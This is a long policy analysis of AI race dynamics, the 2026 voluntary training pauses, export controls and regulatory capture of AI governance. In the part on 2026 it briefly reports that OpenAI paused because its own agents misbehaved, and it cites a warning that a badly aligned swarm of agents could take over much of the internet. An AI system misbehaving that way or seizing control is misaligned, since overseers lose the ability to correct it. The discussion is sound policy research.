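With more than two teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. They then vary what the teams know. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety of µ/(*e* × *n*), where *n* is the number of teams, or 1 if that is larger than 1. Doubling the number of teams then halves their safety, unless it was already at the maximum. For *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give these disaster risks:

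| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, and so does giving them more information. A team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions, while a team that knows nothing can only respond to the average case. But with two teams, and enmity and µ both at 0.5, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge (a risk of 67% against 78%). Extra teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

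These results depend on the strong assumptions that each unit of added safety reduces speed by the same amount, that somebody always builds the AI, and that nobody can stop, make an agreement or respond to a rival's later actions. They also depend on a disaster hurting everyone equally. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), only the careless developer bears the risk, which gives that developer more reason to take care.

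The result about information looks the least secure. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. In this model, a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. This model is probably closer to the truth than the older one, because real developers see some of what their rivals do and adjust. OpenAI plans to publish its perplexity figures over time, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Doing so would add to the danger in most cases of the older model but could help in the newer one.

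Fudenberg and Koh also find that the firms race when the hazard is low and hold back when it is high enough. In between, racing and holding back are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

### How strong the pull is

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the incentive to race. Three developers divide their computing power among customers, safety and capability research during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profits, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. A rule that could lengthen the takeoff by at most 12 months would still lower the chance to 47%.

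These percentages are not forecasts, because the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusts how much the prize depends on speed until the three developers race at the assumed pace, so the model cannot show that today's companies are racing, only what would have to drive them if they were. The industry as a whole would accept another month of delay if it cut the total hazard (roughly the probability of catastrophe, when that is small) by 0.0025. A single racing developer would require a cut of about 0.083, 33 times as much. Of this, 0.0025 comes from delayed profits, 0.005 from the developer counting only a third of the hazard it adds, and the remaining 0.075 from the fear of losing the prize.

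Gan finds that if one developer alone slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the world gets much less safety than from a rule that binds all three developers. A rule that makes every developer spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% reduces the risk only to 54%, because developers respond by racing faster. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which covers controls and audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

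*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from human participants. Pairs chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and the participants' own early choices all made unsafe choices more likely, and a taste for risk alone did not explain the results. A laboratory game is very different from a company with billions of dollars at stake. CFG gives a real example, Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious next to competitors' vehicles.

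### A national crash programme

A state-led crash programme would put a country's leading AI work under government direction to speed it up. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued earlier that year in *Situational Awareness* that the government would have to run such a project, partly because a healthy lead over China would leave room for safety.

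Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is riskier for the country that does it than its supporters assume, that the prize may be smaller, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. They reject the supporters' common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States does better by racing whatever China does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. If racing does make the opponent more likely to race, the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model, because it treats the rival's choice as independent of your own.

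*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes further dangers. A race would leave less time for alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Secrecy would limit public debate, and officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse. Other critics expect a rival to sabotage such a project before it could succeed.

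The Manhattan Project is a discouraging example. One case doesn't prove much, but it shows that a project started to beat a rival can continue after the rival has given up. Its scientists feared a German bomb, but by 1942 Germany had given up on building one during the war. Allied investigators found this out in late 1944, yet the work went on, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union sped up its own programme.

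The best argument for a national project is that it could end the race at home. It would merge several companies into one team, and in Gan's model, going from three developers to two cuts the risk from 75% to 53%. A single project could also protect its AI model files better. But these benefits come from merging the companies and protecting the files, neither of which requires announcing a sprint against China. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, so it doesn't show how China would respond.

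### Talk of winning

In July 2025 the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that when Amodei asked for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins".

Talk like this can speed up a race in two ways. If the public hears that second place means defeat, it will mind losing more, which raises *e*. And where racing and holding back are both stable, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, the other side may use a leader's speech to judge which one to expect. There is little evidence for either effect, since nobody has measured how much a speech changes a company's training plans, let alone a foreign government's.

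Defenders can reply that they are only describing the world. In a plan published in 2017, long before the current American slogans, China's government set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that Macron, who wants stronger oversight, also accepts that a global race is under way and says France will take part. A leader who denied the competition might also struggle to get money for securing data centres. All this supports the claim that competitors exist. It gives weaker support to the claim that whoever comes first takes everything, because that depends on how much the winner would gain.

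### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls are meant to slow China down, which in the model widens the leader's margin *D*. But they can also lead the Chinese government to believe that the United States wants to hold China back permanently, which raises *e*.

The formula *D*/*e* shows how these effects compete. Start with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, so that the leader can afford a safety of 0.5. If controls raise the lead to 0.3 and enmity to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6. If they raise enmity to 0.8 instead, safety falls to about 0.38. Controls help only when they increase the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity. (The model gives both teams the same enmity, which may be wrong for a dispute in which one country imposes the controls and the other suffers them.)

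The evidence on chip export controls is mixed. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests the controls work. But in 2025 the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying some of the chips that Nvidia could still sell them, which gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have had to compete for. Alberto reports that China responded to Amodei's September essay by saying the proposal followed a "Cold War playbook", and that Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

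Amodei wants both controls and slower AI development. He backs restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He has since asked Congress for three bills on the subject, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports them even though he thinks Anthropic itself is racing. Their position is consistent, because if the United States slows down it needs another way to keep its lead, and chips are the easiest thing to control. The danger is that a government adopts the controls but skips the slowdown, which would give China a grievance without giving anyone extra time.

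### Deregulation in a rival's name

Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws also invoked a race with foreign adversaries. The argument is that safety rules slow American companies but not their Chinese competitors. If China removes its own rules for the same reason, both countries become less careful without either gaining an advantage.

The downside of a rule depends on the size of the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He runs one of the companies and wants a slower pace, so his estimate isn't neutral, but a short lead over China makes slowing down look riskier, which weakens his own case. Commentators such as Alberto think China is further behind.

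On Amodei's figures, a six-week delay for every American developer would use up 12% to 23% of the lead over China, if Chinese developers continued at the same speed. If only one company delayed, it would use up almost half of a three-month lead over its nearest American rival. The race among American companies is therefore much closer than the race with China, and a domestic rule would address it directly. Anyone who cites China as a reason not to regulate American companies has to explain why the United States cannot give up a few weeks of its lead.

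A six-week delay could still matter. Rules come in groups, and a dozen such delays would matter more than one. And if AI has begun to speed up its own development, a small lead today could grow into a large one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay did in 2025.

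### Does a lead buy time for safety?

The defence of all four policies is that a country or company well ahead of its rivals has time to stop and fix problems, while one level with them does not. The race model supports this, since the leader's safety rises with *D*.

But the model assumes that the leader uses its whole lead for safety, and real leaders may prefer to keep it or use it to sell more. There is some evidence that they do use it for safety. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The article, which is sceptical of Anthropic, notes that the company explained this only months afterwards.

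How a leader widens its lead also affects how soon dangerous systems arrive. Export controls can widen the gap by slowing the follower, which leaves more time before anyone builds a dangerous system. A crash programme widens it by speeding up the leader, so dangerous systems arrive sooner. If the follower responds by speeding up too, the gap may close again, and everyone has less time than before.

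### The test of 2026

Two leading developers slowed down in 2026 without a law that required it, so the year offers some evidence on whether restraint spreads.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, in force since 24 February, dropped that commitment. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the race model behaves the same way, since it can be only as careful as its lead allows. Such a policy gives the least protection when the race is closest. If two companies are level and both have this policy, neither pauses. In the model, the leader likewise takes no precautions when its lead, *D*, is zero.

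The defence is that a careful company achieves little by stepping aside. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), supposes that things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds the most advanced AI and 60% of the time if anyone else does, so stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But this treats the 60% as fixed, and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's presence at the front makes other companies race harder. If its departure let them slow down enough to raise their chance of a good outcome to 70%, staying would be better only if Anthropic had more than a 50% chance of building the most advanced AI.

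In July, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks.

Amodei took up the letter's phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He said he changed his mind because of AI's growing part in building its successors and because of the break-in. He thought a more capable swarm of agents that was just as badly aligned could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

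Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to allowing the evaluators in. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support. Amodei warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government help.

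A second pause at OpenAI followed later that month. According to NDTV Profit, the company has since complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January. The company wants the time mainly to protect the model's files from theft and to improve the model's alignment, and says it will wait longer if that work isn't finished. Dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research runs continue, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable ones, according to Lotz's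 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides when the work is good enough. New products also kept appearing, including two models on 9 November. One of StanislavKrym's readers suspected that the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and needed its computers for the next stage. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk, and Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule did change.

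Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, though, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay.

Some restraint did spread. OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators, and both companies now want common limits. Whether either company's pause caused the other's is much less clear. OpenAI paused because its own agents had misbehaved, and Anthropic cites its own standards. Nobody outside the companies knows whether their rivals slowed down or used the time to catch up, so the year doesn't really test Gan's result about restraint by one developer.

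US President Trump rejected the slowdown in September, and his officials opposed a global regulator at the United Nations. But he did discuss AI with Xi Jinping on 24 September, when Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The two governments also set up a hotline for AI incidents.

By early December each company had proposed a next step. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI would have developers agree on common limits among themselves, and has not said who would check them or what would happen to a company that broke them. In Gan's model, each developer would still gain by speeding up under a voluntary agreement, which is a reason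 to prefer the law. Others would prohibit superintelligence altogether.

### Telling a real race from an imagined one

In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States did. The American build-up went ahead anyway, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had built a very large force and the two countries were in a real arms race.

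In AI, a rival certainly exists, but it is less clear how fast it is moving and how much it would gain by winning. Evidence on speed should come from people who don't profit from alarm. Useful evidence would include independent tests of Chinese models, counts of the chips that Chinese developers own, and signs of large training runs. A claim that rests only on a competitor's stated ambitions is closer to the Cold War claims of a missile gap, which overstated the number of Soviet missiles.

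It is harder to establish how much winning is worth. If customers switch easily and a follower catches up within a year, coming second is expensive but bearable, and there is little reason to risk disaster to avoid it. Winning is worth much more if the winner can turn a short lead into a permanent advantage. Many people who argue for speed assume this without giving evidence. Faster AI research inside the leading company would be some evidence, especially if its rivals stopped catching up.

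A government that thought a few months' lead would decide the future would be unlikely to sell its rival advanced chips, the main input to AI. It would probably restrict chip sales and secure model files before it acted against state AI laws. Yet in December 2025, three days before he signed the order against those laws, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology.

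None of these signs shows what a rival would do if the other side slowed down. One side can test that only by offering to slow down by a stated amount, and to let the rival check, if the rival slows down too. If the rival rejects a fair offer, the case for racing gets stronger. The incident hotline between Washington and Beijing doesn't test this, because neither government has to slow down to use it.

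## Rules shaped by the companies they govern

Policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said AI companies regularly argue, when lobbying legislators, that safety rules would let China take the lead. The argument may be true, but when legislators get most of their arguments and technical information from the companies they are supposed to regulate, the rules may suit the industry better than the public.

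Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as industry influence producing a policy that goes against the public interest. A bad law therefore isn't capture if no company lobbied for it, nor is a good law that companies wanted. Showing that an AI policy goes against the public interest is hard because people disagree about what that interest requires. The study's interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation.

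The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971. He argued that established firms often want regulation because rules such as licence requirements can keep out competitors. Later scholars extended the idea to firms that get rules weakened, delayed or left unenforced.

### The channels of influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to two current or former congressional staffers, five researchers, and people at ten think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations in the United States and Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels of influence and picked the ones that mattered most at the time.

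| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frame the problem and promote their own standards | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research and promote friendly academics | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical prestige | 7 |
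| Media capture | Sponsor articles and events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns, or give officials personal benefits | 4 |

The counts show which channels outside observers noticed, but do not measure whether those channels changed any law. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence the companies had.

Agenda-setting came first partly because companies had written their own safety policies before governments wrote any rules. One interviewee said that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. This isn't always bad, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, since legislators have to start somewhere. But those who start from a company's policy are likely to check whether the company keeps its promises and may never consider whether it promised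 enough. Another interviewee, a former congressional staffer, said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else.

Companies also control much of the evidence. OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, for example. University researchers could in principle fill the gap, but they often need a company's computers to study large models. A company can benefit from this without bribing anyone, by finding academics who already agree with it and giving them money, computing power and a seat on an advisory board.

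People also move between government and industry, which critics call the revolving door. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French developer Mistral, and lobbied for looser treatment of companies like it in the EU's AI Act. The interviewees disagreed about how much such moves matter. In August 2026 the Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog, began publishing a list of examples, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). Such a list can show that people moved, but not whether any of them made different decisions in office because they hoped for a job.

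Newer work relies on press coverage instead of interviews. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted corporate influence into 27 mechanisms and looked for them in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common mechanisms involved shaping public debate and evading or stretching existing law. The most frequent justifications included the claim that "regulation stifles innovation", complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest. Birhane and colleagues don't claim to measure how much capture occurs. Their method depends on what journalists notice, so it will miss private meetings and pick up plenty of public argument. Even so, the study and the interviews both indicate that companies try to influence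 how people understand the problem as well as the text of the law.

### Lobbyists and election money

Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 lobbyists who worked on AI issues in Washington in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The number of lobbyist-client pairings, which counts a lobbyist once for each client, rose from 1,672 to 6,110 over the same period. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings in 2025, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other clients made up the rest.

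The figures count lobbyists rather than spending, and most of these lobbyists also work on other subjects. The figures include lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles, and frontier developers account for only part of the total. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 31 largest clients, each of which had at least 28 lobbyists. Health care, finance and defence companies also lobby on AI, and they may want to be protected from AI companies as much as they want AI companies protected.

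The industry's election spending has grown too. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch a super PAC called Leading the Future, with commitments of more than $100 million. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI. Meta also set up super PACs. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

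Some of this money cancels out, and none of it proves that a legislator changed a vote. But both sides depend on companies or investors with a stake in frontier AI, so voters whose main concern isn't shared by any AI company will have trouble finding a donor that large.

### Why waiting favours the industry

*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, adds this political power to Collingridge's dilemma. While policymakers learn about a technology by watching people use it, the industry earns more, employs more people and gains more influence. By the time policymakers know the right rule, the industry may be strong enough to block it.

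According to Callander, an industry's political power depends on how many votes it and its suppliers can deliver, how much the public likes it, how much money it has, and where its voters live. A rich company with few employees and a poor reputation may have less power than its market value suggests. He cites the crypto industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections, as a warning.

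A stronger industry also raises *r*, the chance in the earlier calculation that an interim rule lapses although the danger is real. With the original numbers and no hardening, the interim rule has an expected loss of 14 + 14*r*, against 20 for no rule, so it stops being worthwhile when *r* exceeds about 43%. A government that plans to learn before it acts therefore has to protect its ability to act later.

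Callander also describes how politics can lock in a technology. The first companies to succeed are also the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own methods. Later companies then have a reason to copy those methods, even if a different approach would have been better. For frontier AI, this could mean standards that suit today's large language models but that a safer kind of system could not easily meet.

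Callander suggests two remedies. Congress could give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry becomes too powerful, or it could keep the sources of political power in separate firms, so that the companies with the most money do not also have the most jobs and public sympathy. Callander acknowledges that the industry could capture the agency. Breaking up a frontier developer could add competitors to the race, which the race models suggest is usually dangerous, though separating model development from a cloud or advertising business would not add any. The chapter's argument is theoretical and uses no data. AI companies might remain divided enough to check each other, as Callander hopes.

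### Two opposite accusations

Critics accuse large developers of wanting strict rules that keep rivals out, and also of wanting weak rules or none. OpenAI has faced both accusations. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. In June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to soften parts of the AI Act.

The case for the first accusation rests largely on incentives. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. Stigler's theory and Callander's account of technical standards both predict this. But the use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews. In one of them, an economist said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs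 billions of dollars. Dean Ball (2025) adds in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers of this kind in recent decades.

There is more direct evidence that companies try to weaken rules. Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, and those in Europe described attempts to widen the AI Act's open-source exemption and raise its compute thresholds. A congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. Leading the Future spends money to oppose politicians who want more regulation, such as Bores.

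Companies that oppose regulation can benefit from the accusation that safety rules serve large developers. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some who make it, including Andreessen Horowitz. They also cite research on Boston, where the accusation that regulators had served the taxi industry helped to justify deregulating ride services. When someone calls a safety bill a plot by large developers, one way to test their sincerity is to check whether they would support a version without the advantage for those developers.

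Both accusations can be true of the same law. A federal standard could require only what the largest developers already do while overriding stricter state laws. It would be weak on those developers but still create new work for smaller ones.

### What a revenue floor changes

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year, whatever its size, for testing, paperwork and an outside audit. The burden as a share of revenue is:

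burden = fixed cost / yearly revenue

A revenue floor exempts companies below a certain size. With a floor of $500 million, the burden changes as follows:

| Yearly revenue | Burden without a floor | Burden with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| $100 million | 5% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without the floor, the smallest developer spends half its revenue complying with a law that the largest would barely notice. With it, no developer spends more than 1% of its revenue, which removes most of the advantage for large companies that Stigler would worry about.

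The $500 million revenue floor gives companies a weak incentive to stay just below it. A company that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit would give up at most $25 million in sales to avoid a $5 million cost, so the incentive affects only companies with revenue between $500 million and about $525 million.

A more serious problem is that revenue is a poor measure of ability to pay, as well as of danger. By April 2025, Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion and sold no products. A revenue floor would exempt such a company however dangerous its models were. Adding a second test, such as yearly spending on computing power, would cover it while still exempting small firms.

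A legislature could also apply the law to every developer and spread the cost among them. If one developer had $10 million in revenue and another had $10 billion, a levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise just over $10 million, enough to pay for both sets of tests. The smaller company would pay $10,000. A levy would also let the state choose the testers, which matters for reasons other than cost.

Illinois' SB 315 has a $500 million floor, the same as California's frontier law. Only large developers bear its costs, so it is a poor example of incumbents using the law against start-ups. The floor does not strengthen the law's requirements, so the benefit to the public depends on what large developers must do and who checks their work. Legislators can also easily copy the number from state to state, as they did with the threshold of 10^26 operations.

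### Private regulators

Ball's proposal would leave most of the checking to private organisations. He published it while he was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit organisation, and at two think tanks. It develops an idea from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which the scheme would cover. The scheme works like this:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies to write safety and security standards and certify developers.
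2. A developer may choose a body and apply for certification. The body audits it once a year.
3. A certified developer is protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. The private body can withdraw a developer's certification, and the commission can withdraw the body's licence.

If the commission withdraws a body's licence, every developer that body certified loses its protection. Ball means this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, since one client's disaster could expose all the others to lawsuits.

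He prefers private bodies because they can adopt new technology faster than government agencies, which Congress often underfunds even when both parties support their work. Companies could also share safety information through a private body without breaking antitrust law. And a single public regulator would attract lobbying from lawyers, doctors and other professions that AI threatens, who might demand, for example, that a licensed person review everything an AI system produces. Public Citizen's figures give this last concern some support, since most corporate lobbying on AI comes from outside the software industry.

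*Both eyes open* (2023) makes a related argument that a market with many private regulators is more likely to resist capture than a single public regulator, although its mathematical model does not include capture. *Regulatory Markets* is more cautious, because private regulators sell their services to AI companies and so may help those companies cheat on the government's goals.

A simple calculation shows when that temptation is strong. Suppose a private body has *n* developers as clients, each paying the same fee, and one of them fails its audit. If the body refuses certification, that client leaves for a more lenient competitor and *n* − 1 remain. If it certifies the client anyway, there is a chance *p* that the commission finds out and withdraws its licence, which costs it all its clients. On average it then keeps *n*(1 − *p*). Refusing pays better only when:

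*n* − 1 > *n*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > 1/*n*

A body with ten clients should refuse if the chance of losing its licence is above 10%. With two clients, the chance has to be above 50%, and a body with one client never gains by refusing. The frontier industry has only a handful of developers, so dividing them among several competing bodies would leave each with very few clients. The competition that Ball relies on would make each body more dependent on every developer it audits. (The calculation ignores professional pride, reputation and work for other industries, all of which would help.)

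The commission may also hesitate to use its strongest penalty. Withdrawing one licence could suddenly expose two of the largest American AI companies to lawsuits, and officials who fear losing a race with China would be under pressure not to withdraw it. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before 2008. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities later failed.

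The public could still gain from Ball's scheme, because many of the risks that concern him currently get no expert review, and a yearly audit by an auditor with a conflict of interest may be better than none. But the scheme also takes away the public's ability to sue. Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern a technology with so many uses, because judges and juries would set standards unpredictably. Even if he is right, it would be safer to start with the audits and grant protection from lawsuits only after the private bodies have shown that they sometimes give a client a failing result.

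### California's two bills

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a version of this idea in California in 2025 as SB 813, which Fathom sponsored. The original bill would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The 2025 version of AB 1405, a bill from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, required auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

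OpenAI and Anthropic backed both bills in September 2026. They may sincerely want outside checks, which both had promised that month to accept. They may also want protection from lawsuits, or auditors whose standards they can influence. It is better to judge the bills by their contents than by the companies' motives. Rules for auditors help the public regardless of who supports them, provided the state can remove a bad auditor. A defence in court benefits developers, so legislators should expect something in return, such as the right to choose the auditor or to publish the results.

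### The White House Accord

Companies commit to even less under the White House Accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Because the Accord isn't legally binding, a company that broke it would face embarrassment at most, unless its public statements amounted to deceiving customers or investors.

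An external auditor is an improvement if it can inspect internal systems, report problems publicly and keep its role after disagreeing with the company. If the company can replace it at will, the auditor has an incentive to please the company, as a private body with one client does. The Accord could also make matters worse if legislators treated it as a reason not to pass a law. It is probably useful as a record of what six companies say they can do, because none of them can easily claim later that an outside audit is impossible.

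### The need for industry expertise

Defenders of industry involvement have a point when they say that regulators can't write sensible rules without the companies. Frontier developers employ many of the people who understand these systems best, and only the developers have full access to the models. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. A regulator that refused to talk to developers would make more mistakes, some of them expensive or dangerous.

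*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws a different conclusion from the same fact, warning that lawmakers who regulate in haste may expose the public to capture. Policymakers who know they lack expertise ask the dominant companies for it, and those companies have their own interests. Yet a legislature that waits will still depend on the companies unless it builds its own knowledge in the meantime, and in Callander's account the industry will be stronger by then.

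A regulator can take information from companies without letting them decide what the rule should be. It can require developers by law to hand over test results, so that access doesn't depend on their consent. It can also ask rival companies, former employees and outside researchers for the same information. Public hearings usually take place after a proposal has been drafted, but a European interviewee told Wei and colleagues that the earliest stage of consultation, before any draft exists, may be the most important, because the draft fixes what the law will look like.

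### Which safeguards are worth having

Government technical staff are probably the best investment, since they counter several channels of industry influence at once. An official who can run a capability evaluation doesn't have to rely on the developer's summary and is less likely to defer to a famous executive. Ball, who is sceptical of a central regulator, acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes recruited capable people by most accounts. Who pays the staff also matters. Companies have helped fund technical advisers in Congress, and a former staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical expertise in congressional offices makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That may reflect better understanding, the funders' interests, or both. Public funding would at least rule out the funders' interests as an explanation.

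An auditor's independence depends on who chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. Judging whether an AI system is dangerous is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and very few organisations can do it. But none of the three changes depends on what the auditor is measuring, and a levy on developers could pay for them.

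Disclosure rules require little effort, but they only weakly limit industry influence. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that such rules would be enough, and one said that publishing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Still, Tanglis and O'Grady could count AI lobbyists only because the law requires lobbyists to report their work. Disclosure should extend to industry funding of university research and think tanks, which the interviewees considered a more important channel of influence than donations.

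Cooling-off periods, which stop officials from taking certain jobs for a time after they leave government, have a bigger downside. An engineer may decide not to join a regulator if she would have to stay out of the industry for two years after leaving. Her technical knowledge could also go out of date in that time, because the field moves so fast. A narrower ban, on lobbying her old colleagues or working for a company she personally supervised, would target the conflict of interest and leave most jobs open. Government ethics offices would need to understand AI companies well enough to enforce this ban, and one interviewee said that their reviews are less rigorous for AI than for older industries.

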